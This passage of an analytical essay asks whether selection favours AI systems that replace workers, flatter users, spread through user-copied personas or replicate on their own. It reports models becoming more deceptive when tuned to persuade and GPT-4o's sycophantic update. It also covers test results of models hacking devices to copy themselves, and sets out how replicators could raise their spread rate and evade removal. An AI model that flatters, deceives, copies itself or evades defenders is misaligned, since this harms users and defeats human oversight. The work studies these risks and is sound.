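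Cheaper work can also raise the demand for human labor. Suppose AI reduces the human time needed to build a website from 100 hours to 60. Total human hours will rise if the lower price leads customers to order more than 1.67 times as many websites, and fall if they order fewer than that.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, offers some encouraging evidence. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed budgets for AI-related projects were about 52% higher than those of comparable projects. Hourly AI-related contracts also involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days, although the advertised hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. But a project to set up an AI system may be large for reasons unrelated to cheaper work. The comparison also leaves out projects that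 clients never posted because they used AI instead of a freelancer.

Higher demand would protect workers without refuting the claim about selection. Lower prices could create more human work for years while the most autonomous products steadily displaced less autonomous ones. Workers would then be protected only as long as some part of the work still needed a person, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear.

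### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would show whether more autonomous products gain market share when price and quality are equal. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Market share of the more autonomous products | How average autonomy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Selection for replacement | Rises | Customers move to the more autonomous products |
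| Design | Stays about the same | Most developers' new versions become more autonomous, whether or not customers move |
| Buyers prefer assistance | Falls | Any increase comes from redesign, against customers' preferences |

Researchers can already use card records like those Egan and colleagues used to see when customers leave one service for another, but these records don't measure how much each product does without help. Researchers would also have to rate the products for autonomy, for example by counting how often each one asks a question or hands a task back before finishing it. Business contracts would be more informative than consumer subscriptions, because employers are the buyers with the most to gain from replacing people.

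Holding quality equal is the hardest part. A model that makes fewer mistakes needs less correction, so it is both better and more autonomous, and customers who choose it may care only about the mistakes. A developer could get around this by randomly assigning business customers to one of two versions of the same model at the same price, one that stops for approval at each stage and one that carries on to the end. If customers with the second version renewed more often and used it more, that would be good evidence that customers prefer autonomy itself.

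The developer's next decision would matter as much as the customers' choices. If the developer made the next model stop for approval less often because the second version had sold better, the trait would have passed to a successor through selection. If the developer had decided to remove the approvals before seeing the results, the change would come from design, even though the new model might look the same.

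## Whether systems that get themselves kept or copied are favoured

One AI agent may win customers because it saves them time, and another because it praises every decision they make. Both spread through their own traits, which is what self-propagation means, but they don't raise the same concern. Discussions of the subject often merge three reasons why a system might spread in this way:

- It is useful. People copy a translation program because it makes fewer errors than its rivals.
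- It pleases or binds its users. People keep a chatbot because it flatters them, because they have grown attached to it, or because it holds years of their conversations.
- It aims to be copied. The system chooses its actions because they will lead people to keep or copy it.

Only the last two support the worry that selection will favour AI at people's expense. A system can please or bind users without intending to, just as something can be selfish in the evolutionary sense without having a motive.

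Useful traits are hard to separate from pleasing ones, since people reasonably value pleasant company. One test is whether users still value the trait once they understand it. Someone who learns that a chatbot praises every business plan will stop trusting its praise, but nobody values a translator less after learning that it is accurate. To find out whether a system pleases users in order to be kept or copied, researchers would have to change what leads to copying and see whether the behaviour changes too. If a chatbot flatters users just as much when researchers tell it in its instructions that flattery gets models withdrawn, the flattery is probably a habit rather than an attempt to be kept or copied.

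### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether tuning a model to win over an audience also makes it less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three contests: selling electronics, winning votes, and getting attention for news on social media.

For each product, candidate or news article, the model wrote competing messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people, who each chose one message and gave a reason. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then had the trained models compete against the untrained ones on new material, and used GPT-4o to flag false or harmful messages.

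The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, and its election figures come from different models. The table pairs each gain with the harm in the same model, using the second version of the training. Each gain is the number of percentage points above 50%, the rate at which an untrained model would win against itself.

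| Contest and model | Gain in win rate | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.78% | 5.53% |

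Dishonesty rose in five of the six rows, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The largest rise was the 188.6% in disinformation reported in the abstract, which took Qwen from a very low rate to a fairly low one. But success and dishonesty did not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. The rise in Llama's sales row is uncertain, because the trained and untrained models had exactly the same rate in two of the three runs of the automated check.

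The extra false messages are too few to explain most of the gains. Qwen's false posts rose by 3.1 percentage points. If each of those posts won all its contests because it was false, and would have won half of them if accurate, that would add about 1.6 points to the win rate, out of a gain of 7.5. For Llama's sales pitches, the same calculation gives less than 0.2 points out of 5.9. The rest must have come from something else, such as livelier writing or exaggeration too mild for the check to flag, and the deception may have been a by-product. A direct test would compare how often false and accurate messages from the same model won.

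El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The gains in success remained. Misleading sales claims and populist language rose again, by averages of 18% and 19%, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by about 6%. They also showed pairs of product descriptions to people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases. This confirms that the training made the model more persuasive to real customers, but it doesn't show whether they were responding to the deception.

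A later study, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), bears on whether such side effects would build up. The researchers seeded models with a trait and then trained them over several rounds. In one set-up, each new model started from the previous one and learned to prefer the previous model's answers to the original model's. Superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone often grew with each round, sometimes to an extreme. When the researchers restarted every round from the original model, the traits mostly stopped growing.

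These results fit El and Zou's concern about markets that keep rewarding the same thing, but they don't replicate the experiment. Roe and colleagues set the preference themselves, without an audience, and did not test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, in this set-up. Harris's model, in which deception adds to fitness, therefore still needs better evidence that deception wins customers.

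### The flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI used its customers' reactions to choose a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the process, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates and gave some users the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. These users preferred the answers of a version that staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

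The team that handled ChatGPT's tone thought that HH, an update to the chatbot, was too eager to praise users and keep them talking. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But the company had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released HH on April 25 because the results from users were good. Customers soon complained of absurd praise. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

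Selection acted at two points. During training, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. After training, users' behaviour helped pick HH from the finalists. Choosing one of a handful takes only two or three bits of information, so this is a real example of the weak but influential outer selection that Gwern describes.

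Users and managers both did the selecting, and neither group intended to produce a sycophantic model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model's goals clearly differed from those the company wanted, since the company's published guidelines have a section against sycophancy. This is close to Darwin's unconscious selection, and people disliked the result once they noticed it.

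The user tests are only moderate evidence that flattery made HH spread. HH also included changes to memory and fresher data, and people may have returned for those. Flattery is still a likely cause, because OpenAI concluded that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. However, HH's advantage lasted through a small trial but disappeared within days of the full release, when customers could compare their experiences in public.

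HH had no obvious successors, but the flattery continued after OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, and described its responses as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, and that Sam Altman said the same of "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. In biology, a gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one on the same chromosome, which is called hitchhiking. Similarly, a company that can release only whole models may keep a trait it dislikes because it comes with useful ones.

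### The removal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, was a more serious correction, though it seems to have worked better on flattery than on dependence. OpenAI made it less validating and more willing to challenge delusions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes SpiralBench, a test in which one language model plays a user over 20 turns, starting from prompts about subjects such as conspiracies and AI consciousness. In this test, GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more. Researchers at MIT also found it much better in simulated mental health crises, but it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

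Some customers found GPT-5 cold and said they had lost a friend. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers after they protested. The customers who cared most may have been a small minority. OpenAI's safety team found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, or about 1.2 million people at the time.

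GPT-4o stayed for another six months. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates its popularity, since only paying customers could choose it. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access.

Customers protested again. The #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), but this time OpenAI went ahead. The model remained available to software developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users also tried to build their own versions. OpenAI has not published the weights, so these users could imitate the model's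 style or pay to run it on OpenAI's computers, but they couldn't preserve the model itself.

In this case people selected a way of talking. OpenAI says it brought GPT-4o back partly because subscribers preferred its warmth, and that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Engineers, influenced by the customers' protest, deliberately carried the trait over to these successors. In the Price equation, this belongs to the transmission term.

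Competition pushed OpenAI in the same direction. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. An accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Hendrycks could cite this as competition pulling a company back from a correction it had just made. But a model can become warmer without becoming more sycophantic. The episode supports his view only if later models became both, and OpenAI's announcement includes no measurements of sycophancy.

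People defended GPT-4o because they liked it, as they might defend a radio programme, so GPT-4o need not have aimed at its own survival.

### Personas that prompt users to spread them

Some people go further than defending a chatbot and post messages on its behalf. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes chatbots that take on a persona preoccupied with spirals, recursion and its own awakening. Their users publish manifestos, campaign for AI rights and share two kinds of text. A "seed" is a prompt meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. A "spore" stores the details of one persona so that the persona can reappear in a new chat or on another company's model.

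Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April. The timing suggests that the March 27 update of GPT-4o caused the rise. That update seems to be the version OpenAI went back to after withdrawing HH. ChatGPT also gained a memory of past conversations on April 10, which users credit with helping, but the rise had already begun.

Lopez looked through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. In the comments under *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez reports 115 recorded cases, guesses that the true number is between about 2,000 and tens of thousands, and admits to not being very organised about collecting data. Few of the cases came with transcripts. The search found only people who had posted in public, so it missed any persona that never led its user to post. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often such personas lead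 people to spread them.

Other researchers have used more direct evidence. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said that chatbots had drawn them away from reality. Interviews with nine volunteers can't show how common the experience is. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) draws on the conversations themselves. In one, a user asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into several chats, revising it as they went.

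**Variation and inheritance.** That user's message varied and passed from chat to chat, although a person requested it and did all the copying. Lopez's cases vary too, and some personas oppose the spiral doctrine, apparently because their users do. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, about half produced a similar character. One commenter used a short text to get the same persona from models made by four other companies, though models that reason before answering tended to drop it. This evidence is informal, but it suggests that a persona can pass between models without any change to their weights.

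Evidence that seeds differ in fitness is missing, since neither the essay nor its comments give figures on whether some seeds spread faster than others. It is also unclear whether seeds could keep the phenomenon going by themselves. If a seed works half the time, and one in ten of the people it works for post a new one, an average of 20 people must try each seed to keep the number of seeds constant. If fewer try it, the seeds will die out unless chatbots keep producing new personas unprompted.

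Chatbots may produce most of these personas afresh rather than by copying. Lopez thinks GPT-4o was almost the only model that did so unprompted, and notes that some users were upset to find that other people's chatbots had produced the same "insights" as their own. Those users had probably not copied one another, so their personas may have arisen separately, like some of the cheats in Vaid's experiments.

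Flattery could also explain much of the harm without any self-spreading persona. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models conversations between a chatbot that tends to agree and a user who reasons well from the evidence. For example, suppose a user is 10% confident in an idea and believes a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with it if it is true. After five agreements, the user should be 78% confident. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the idea was true, those agreements gave the user no evidence for it.

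Users also have their own reasons for posting seeds. Many believe that the persona is conscious and needs help, or enjoy feeling chosen. One commenter on Lopez's essay considers this misguided altruism, and objects that parasites don't usually have voluntary hosts. Lopez replies that a host's consent doesn't settle whether something is parasitic. That seems right for the evolutionary question, but we can't predict which seeds will spread without knowing why people post them.

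Lopez leaves open whether the personas act deliberately. The stated purpose of some manifestos is to enter the training data of future models, but this doesn't show that the personas have that aim, because a language model can write a speech about wanting to survive just as it can write one for a fictional pirate. To show an aim, researchers would need to find that a persona changes its tactics when different ones would spread it better.

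### Is the meme evolving?

Raymond Douglas's follow-up essay, *Persona Parasitology*, argues that the thing being copied is a meme and the persona is only a symptom. A persona could then be sincerely friendly while the text that produces it spreads at its users' expense. Douglas expects the harm to depend on how the meme spreads. A meme that relies on a long relationship does better if its user stays well. One that spreads through public posts depends on the user only until the posts are up, and one that spreads through training data depends on the user even less.

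If this is right, selection should produce specialised strains, such as some suited to private relationships and others to Reddit. Douglas wrote that if the personas still looked much the same in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. Researchers could test the prediction by comparing seeds from 2025 with recent ones and recording where each spread.

A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* objects that there are no reproductive loops, because training produces a model's behaviour and copies of its weights contain no errors. This is a good objection to treating the model as the parasite, but it is much weaker against seeds, because people copy and alter them. Another objection is that people and chatbots can improve a seed on purpose, without waiting for selection. Douglas accepts that this could happen but still expects much of the improvement to come from selection, as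 it may have with religions.

The phenomenon has shrunk, though nobody has measured by how much. Lopez noticed it shrinking in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. A commenter on Douglas's essay who had tracked the original cases, probably Lopez, found about half still active in December. A Reddit moderator had the impression that such posts had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier number. The decline suggests that the personas depended heavily on one model. But the December count can't show whether they could survive without it, because paying customers had GPT-4o until February.

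Entering the training data of later models would be a more durable route. The traits Roe and colleagues studied included a mystical "bliss" persona that talks about the Spiral in much the same language. They trained each new model on answers written by the one before, always starting from the same original model. With enough examples, the persona lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing stronger. In a similar experiment with documents instead of answers, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. When traits grew, the writing usually deteriorated, in one case into strings of emojis.

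So a persona can pass to a new model through text alone, but it rarely gets stronger that way. The experiment also made transmission easier, since every training example came from the previous model. Manifestos would be a tiny fraction of real training data, and developers could filter many of them out.

### A check in four parts

Four findings are necessary to show that selection favours a trait because it gets a system kept or copied, and that developers can't easily stop it:

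1. The trait is real. Someone has measured it directly and has not just inferred it from the system's popularity.
2. It helps the system spread. Versions with the trait gain more users or copies than similar versions without it.
3. Successors inherit it. Later versions have the trait because earlier ones did.
4. It survives correction. The trait persists or comes back after developers try to remove it.

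| Case | Trait | Effect on spread | Inheritance | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou's tuned models | Yes, but small and uneven | Not shown; most of the gain had other causes | Not tested over generations | Rose despite instructions to be truthful; retraining not tested |
| Flattery in GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes | Probable in user trials, then reversed in public | The withdrawn update left none; the March version shared the trait | Outlasted the first correction; much weaker in GPT-5 |
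| GPT-4o's warmth | Yes, by users' and OpenAI's accounts | Yes; it helped win a six-month reprieve | Yes, by design | Returned after GPT-5, because OpenAI chose to restore it |
| Spiral personas | Yes, in a biased sample | Unknown | Between chats and users, yes; into later models, only in experiments | Partial; about half the tracked cases were still active in December 2025 |

GPT-4o's warmth comes closest to passing all four parts of the check, but it is the least clearly harmful trait in the table. The evidence on flattery is weaker, especially on whether it returns after a thorough correction. OpenAI could settle much of this by running the same sycophancy test on every candidate it shows to users and publishing the scores alongside the users' preferences. If the more flattering candidates kept winning and scores rose again after each correction, flattery would pass all four parts. If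 scores stayed low through several releases while user preferences still helped choose the winner, that would support Boudry's view that laboratories can breed such traits out.

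## Whether AI can reproduce without human decisions

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o because the company decided where the model ran, and even the spiral personas needed people to paste them into new chats. An AI system that copied itself onto other people's computers and kept running there would not need a company to run it or users to copy it. Boudry and Friederich reject Hendrycks's prediction for AI that people breed, but they agree with him about AI that reproduces unsupervised and competes for computing time and money over many generations. They would expect that competition to produce agents that strive for dominance and resist being switched off.

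A domesticated population goes feral when it regains control of its reproduction. This can be a matter of degree. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often consider them only partly domesticated. For AI, Boudry and Friederich give the example of a system that copies itself without human supervision, as a computer virus does. They think human error could release such a system, and they can't rule out that someone would deliberately make AI systems fight for survival.

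### Copying, reproducing and evolving

A program can copy itself if it can make one working duplicate. It can keep reproducing only if its copies make further copies at least as fast as people delete them. To evolve, the copies must also differ in ways that affect how well they spread, and pass those differences on, so a worm whose copies are all identical could reach a million computers without evolving.

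An early experiment at Fudan University tested only whether AI models could copy themselves. Two open models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), made running copies of themselves on a separate file system in 50% and 90% of trials. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* answers "yes and no" to whether this should worry people. The result provides little evidence about whether the copies could have found new computers or survived attempts to remove them.

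*RepliBench*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a more demanding definition. It counts an AI as replicating autonomously only if its copies can themselves keep spreading online, so producing a perfect copy is not enough.

### The reproduction threshold

Let R be the average number of lasting copies that each running copy leaves, where a lasting copy is one that survives long enough to have a chance to reproduce. A line started by one copy has on average R members in the next generation, R² in the one after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the average total, including the original, is:

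1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

At R = 0.8, the line ends after about five copies. At R = 1.2, it grows about sixfold in ten generations.

| R | Average total from one copy | Average number in the tenth generation | Chance that the line dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.001 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.6 | 100% |
| 1.2 | No limit until vulnerable computers run out | 6.2 | 69% |
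| 2.0 | No limit until vulnerable computers run out | 1,024 | 20% |

The last column assumes that the number of new copies each copy makes follows a Poisson distribution, the simplest model of chance variation. A line with R = 1.2 then usually dies out early, while it has only a few members. But if ten such lines start separately, the chance that at least one survives is about 98%.

Defenders therefore don't have to find every copy. Suppose each running copy tries six devices and gets a new copy working on 40% of them, which makes 2.4 new copies on average. If half of the new copies last long enough to try to reproduce, R is 1.2. If faster detection and shutdown mean that only a third last that long, R is 0.8 and the line dies out.

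Cost lowers R in the same way. An agent that rents a computer for $10 a day and earns $8 will run out of money. If five agents each earn $12, their combined surplus is $10 a day, enough to rent a computer for a sixth. *The next ecology*, a discussion on LessWrong, covers whether an AI could earn its own running costs. An agent on stolen computers pays no rent, but the more computing power it takes, the more likely the owner is to notice.

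A line of copies with R below 1 can also evolve an R above 1. Suppose 1,000 copies escape with R = 0.8. They will produce about 4,000 more copies before the line dies out. If one new copy in 1,000 has an inherited change that raises R to 1.2, about four such variants will appear, and the chance that at least one starts a lasting line is about 70%. If defenders had held R at 0.5, that chance would be about 27%. Defenders therefore have reason to push R well below 1, even though any value below 1 stops the original line.

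### What the tests have found

In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the AI Security Institute divided replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of where they are stored, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping those copies running for long periods. They tested five leading models on 86 tasks and concluded that none was a credible threat, although the models succeeded on many components and were improving rapidly. Their conclusion is now useful mainly as a record of what models could do at the time.

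By May 2026, Palisade Research had combined several of the steps. Euronews (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba broke into computers, copied themselves and used the copies to attack more machines. The researchers had planted security flaws in the target computers. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and says the results might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

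A large model is also hard to move unnoticed. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert who says that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present because it needs so many resources. He is more worried about criminals who use AI agents to speed up familiar kinds of attack. Such attacks would be harmful, but people would still be choosing which programs to run.

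Both objections apply best to large models and well-defended companies. But in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman warned that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. No one could shut off such a replicator from a central point.

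They tested parts of this separately:

- **Running a model on cheap devices.** The researchers bought 15 TV boxes for about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, gives its speed as 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. People set this up, so it shows that the hardware is sufficient, not that an AI could have done the work.
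- **Coping with unfamiliar hardware.** A 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware.
- **The whole sequence.** On an isolated network of eight emulated Android devices, the open model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, it reached seven in the other trial.

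The researchers made the last test easier by removing some security steps, according to *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Saxton quotes them as calling the results an upper bound. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

These results also fall short of self-replication because, according to 华尔街见闻, GLM-5.2 was spreading a different model, with 8 billion parameters, and the 9-billion-parameter model was also installing a model other than itself. An AI system carried out every step, but the test doesn't show that the installed model could have repeated them. If it couldn't, its R would be zero, however many devices GLM-5.2 reached.

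The models small enough to spread easily are also the least reliable. Saxton ran a 1-billion-parameter model on a home computer with 4 GB of memory, as much as each TV box has, and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model switched on a garage light that was not on the list. This was an informal trial of one model, but a replicator that made such basic mistakes would struggle to complete a long sequence of steps.

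Zhou and Freeman expect the trade-off to weaken quickly. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they expect them to match GLM-5.2's results by the end of 2026, and small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon afterwards. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) presents this as a warning that small models might replicate autonomously by the end of the year, but the forecast for that date covers only performance in simplified tests. Saxton quotes the researchers as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

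None of these results gives an estimate of R in the real world. Zhou and Freeman suggest that a replicator might double every few days, but a population keeps doubling only if its R is above 1. A replicator that doubled every five days could grow from one device to two million in about 15 weeks if nobody responded and vulnerable devices didn't run out. To estimate R, researchers would have to let a model spread for several generations in a closed network with ordinary security while defenders tried to remove it.

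Ordinary malware suggests that a self-copying AI would have plenty of devices to spread to. 华尔街见闻 cites Kimwolf, a network that at its peak had more than two million hijacked devices, mostly off-brand TV boxes and cheap routers. In groups of 15, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, though their combined computing power would equal only about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each copy would produce just 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day, so a task that needed a million tokens would take about a month.

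### What a replicator could inherit

Software copies a replicator's weights exactly, so they would be a poor source of variation. But Zhou and Freeman also let each generation leave notes for the next about problems it had solved while setting up the model. 华尔街见闻 reports that this raised the success rate from 45% to as much as 84%. If R were 0.8 at a 45% success rate and nothing else changed, it would be about 1.5 at 84%.

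This result is the most relevant to the evolutionary argument because it shows how a replicator could meet all of Lewontin's conditions without retraining. Copies could write different notes, pass them on, and spread faster if the notes were good. The improvement is inherited learning, so most of it belongs to the transmission term. Selection would begin when lines with better notes outgrew lines with worse ones, but the experiment doesn't show how far selection could go.

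Some agents could vary even more easily. *Personality self-replicators* discusses agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and a freely available program that uses a language model to do the thinking. To reproduce, such an agent needs to copy only the text files, which are far smaller than any model's weights and easy to alter. According to the essay, these agents are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence but will probably be as hard to shut down as computer viruses, and evolution could quickly make the problem worse. Unlike a model that carries its own weights, however, they depend on access to a separate language model. If a company supplies that model and can recognise the agents, it can cut them all off at once.

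### Would feral AI direct its own evolution?

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI which escaped human control might plan its own evolution, deciding which features to develop and which to discard, rather than evolve blindly. They question why a superintelligent AI would rely on clumsy trial and error when it could design its successors.

This is a good objection to the claim that feral AI must evolve as wild animals do, but it gives little reassurance about safety, and Boudry and Friederich don't offer it as a guarantee. Dogs became friendly because the people breeding them wanted friendly dogs. An AI that directed its own evolution would select for traits that suited its own goals, and people would have lost the control that the whole case for domestication depends on.

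Even if each group of AIs plans ahead, selection between groups can still happen without anyone planning it. Suppose 100 groups of equal size escape, and 99 of them decide to stop growing while the other doubles in size every week. After seven weeks, the growing group will be 128 times its original size and make up more than half of the population. To avoid this, the groups would need to agree on a limit to growth and enforce it, which is the same problem that competing companies face.

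The first feral AIs may have little foresight. In Quillette, Boudry quotes Müller and colleagues' view that evolvable AI might pose risks long before it reached human-level intelligence, and Anthropic's warning is about small models. A network with the power of 40 H100 chips could not train a leading model, but it could more easily rewrite notes and instructions. The AI would write these on purpose, but the ones that lasted would be those in copies that defenders had failed to remove.

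A reader of Boudry's Substack essay is optimistic for a different reason. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. AI that developers had selected for docility might likewise stay fairly docile after it escaped. A copied model keeps all its training, which supports this argument. But a model whose training makes it refuse to break into devices won't copy itself onto them. The first feral population would come from the models that didn't refuse, including any whose safety training someone had removed, so it would not be representative of domesticated AI.

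### Would a successful replicator spare its hosts?

The same reader argues that harming people would be bad for a replicator. A virus that kills its host quickly has less time to infect anyone else, so selection often makes viruses milder in a species they have lived in for a long time. An AI that depended on people might therefore evolve to spread well and do little harm. Boudry replies that selection ultimately depends only on how well something spreads, so harm matters only when it affects spreading.

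Selection favours milder replicators only when people respond quickly enough to harm. A mild replicator might make one lasting copy every ten weeks and go unnoticed for 12 weeks. Its R, the average number of lasting copies it makes before removal, would be 1.2. A more harmful one might make a lasting copy every two weeks but slow its device so badly that the owner replaces the device after three weeks. Its R would be 1.5, so it would spread faster. If owners replaced the device after two weeks instead, its R would fall to 1.0 and the mild one would spread faster.

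The effect of selection to preserve the host also depends on who counts as the host. A replicator on a TV box depends on the box continuing to work, but not on the owner's bank account being safe or on a hospital whose computers it attacks. Selection would therefore favor replicators that keep the device working and perhaps avoid annoying its owner. Harm to anyone else would reduce R only if it led people to search for the replicator, and a replicator could avoid a search by hiding the harm as well as by doing less of it.

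The reader who proposed the biological comparison notes that pathogens tend to be most harmful just after they jump to a new species, before selection has had time to act. Every device would be a new kind of host for the first AI replicators, and people could suffer a great deal before milder variants evolved.

The history of computer viruses and worms gives Boudry a better reason to doubt that feral AI would take over. Viruses and worms have been in the wild since the 1980s, with billions of machines to infect, and have not come close to bringing down civilisation. He expects feral AI to face the same permanent arms race with the security industry. This is good evidence that software can spread by itself without taking over. It is weaker evidence about software that evolves, because most computer viruses, according to Boudry and Friederich's own paper, have no source of variation. In his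 reply to readers, Boudry describes viruses as constantly mutating, which is hard to reconcile with the paper. An AI replicator could also work out how to spread to unfamiliar devices by itself, whereas an ordinary worm usually needs a person to write a new version.

A permanent arms race could still be harmful. Boudry points out in Quillette that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort. Zhou and Freeman recommend making devices harder to infect, but they also advise preparing for a world where replicators "are here to stay", as quoted by ABC News.
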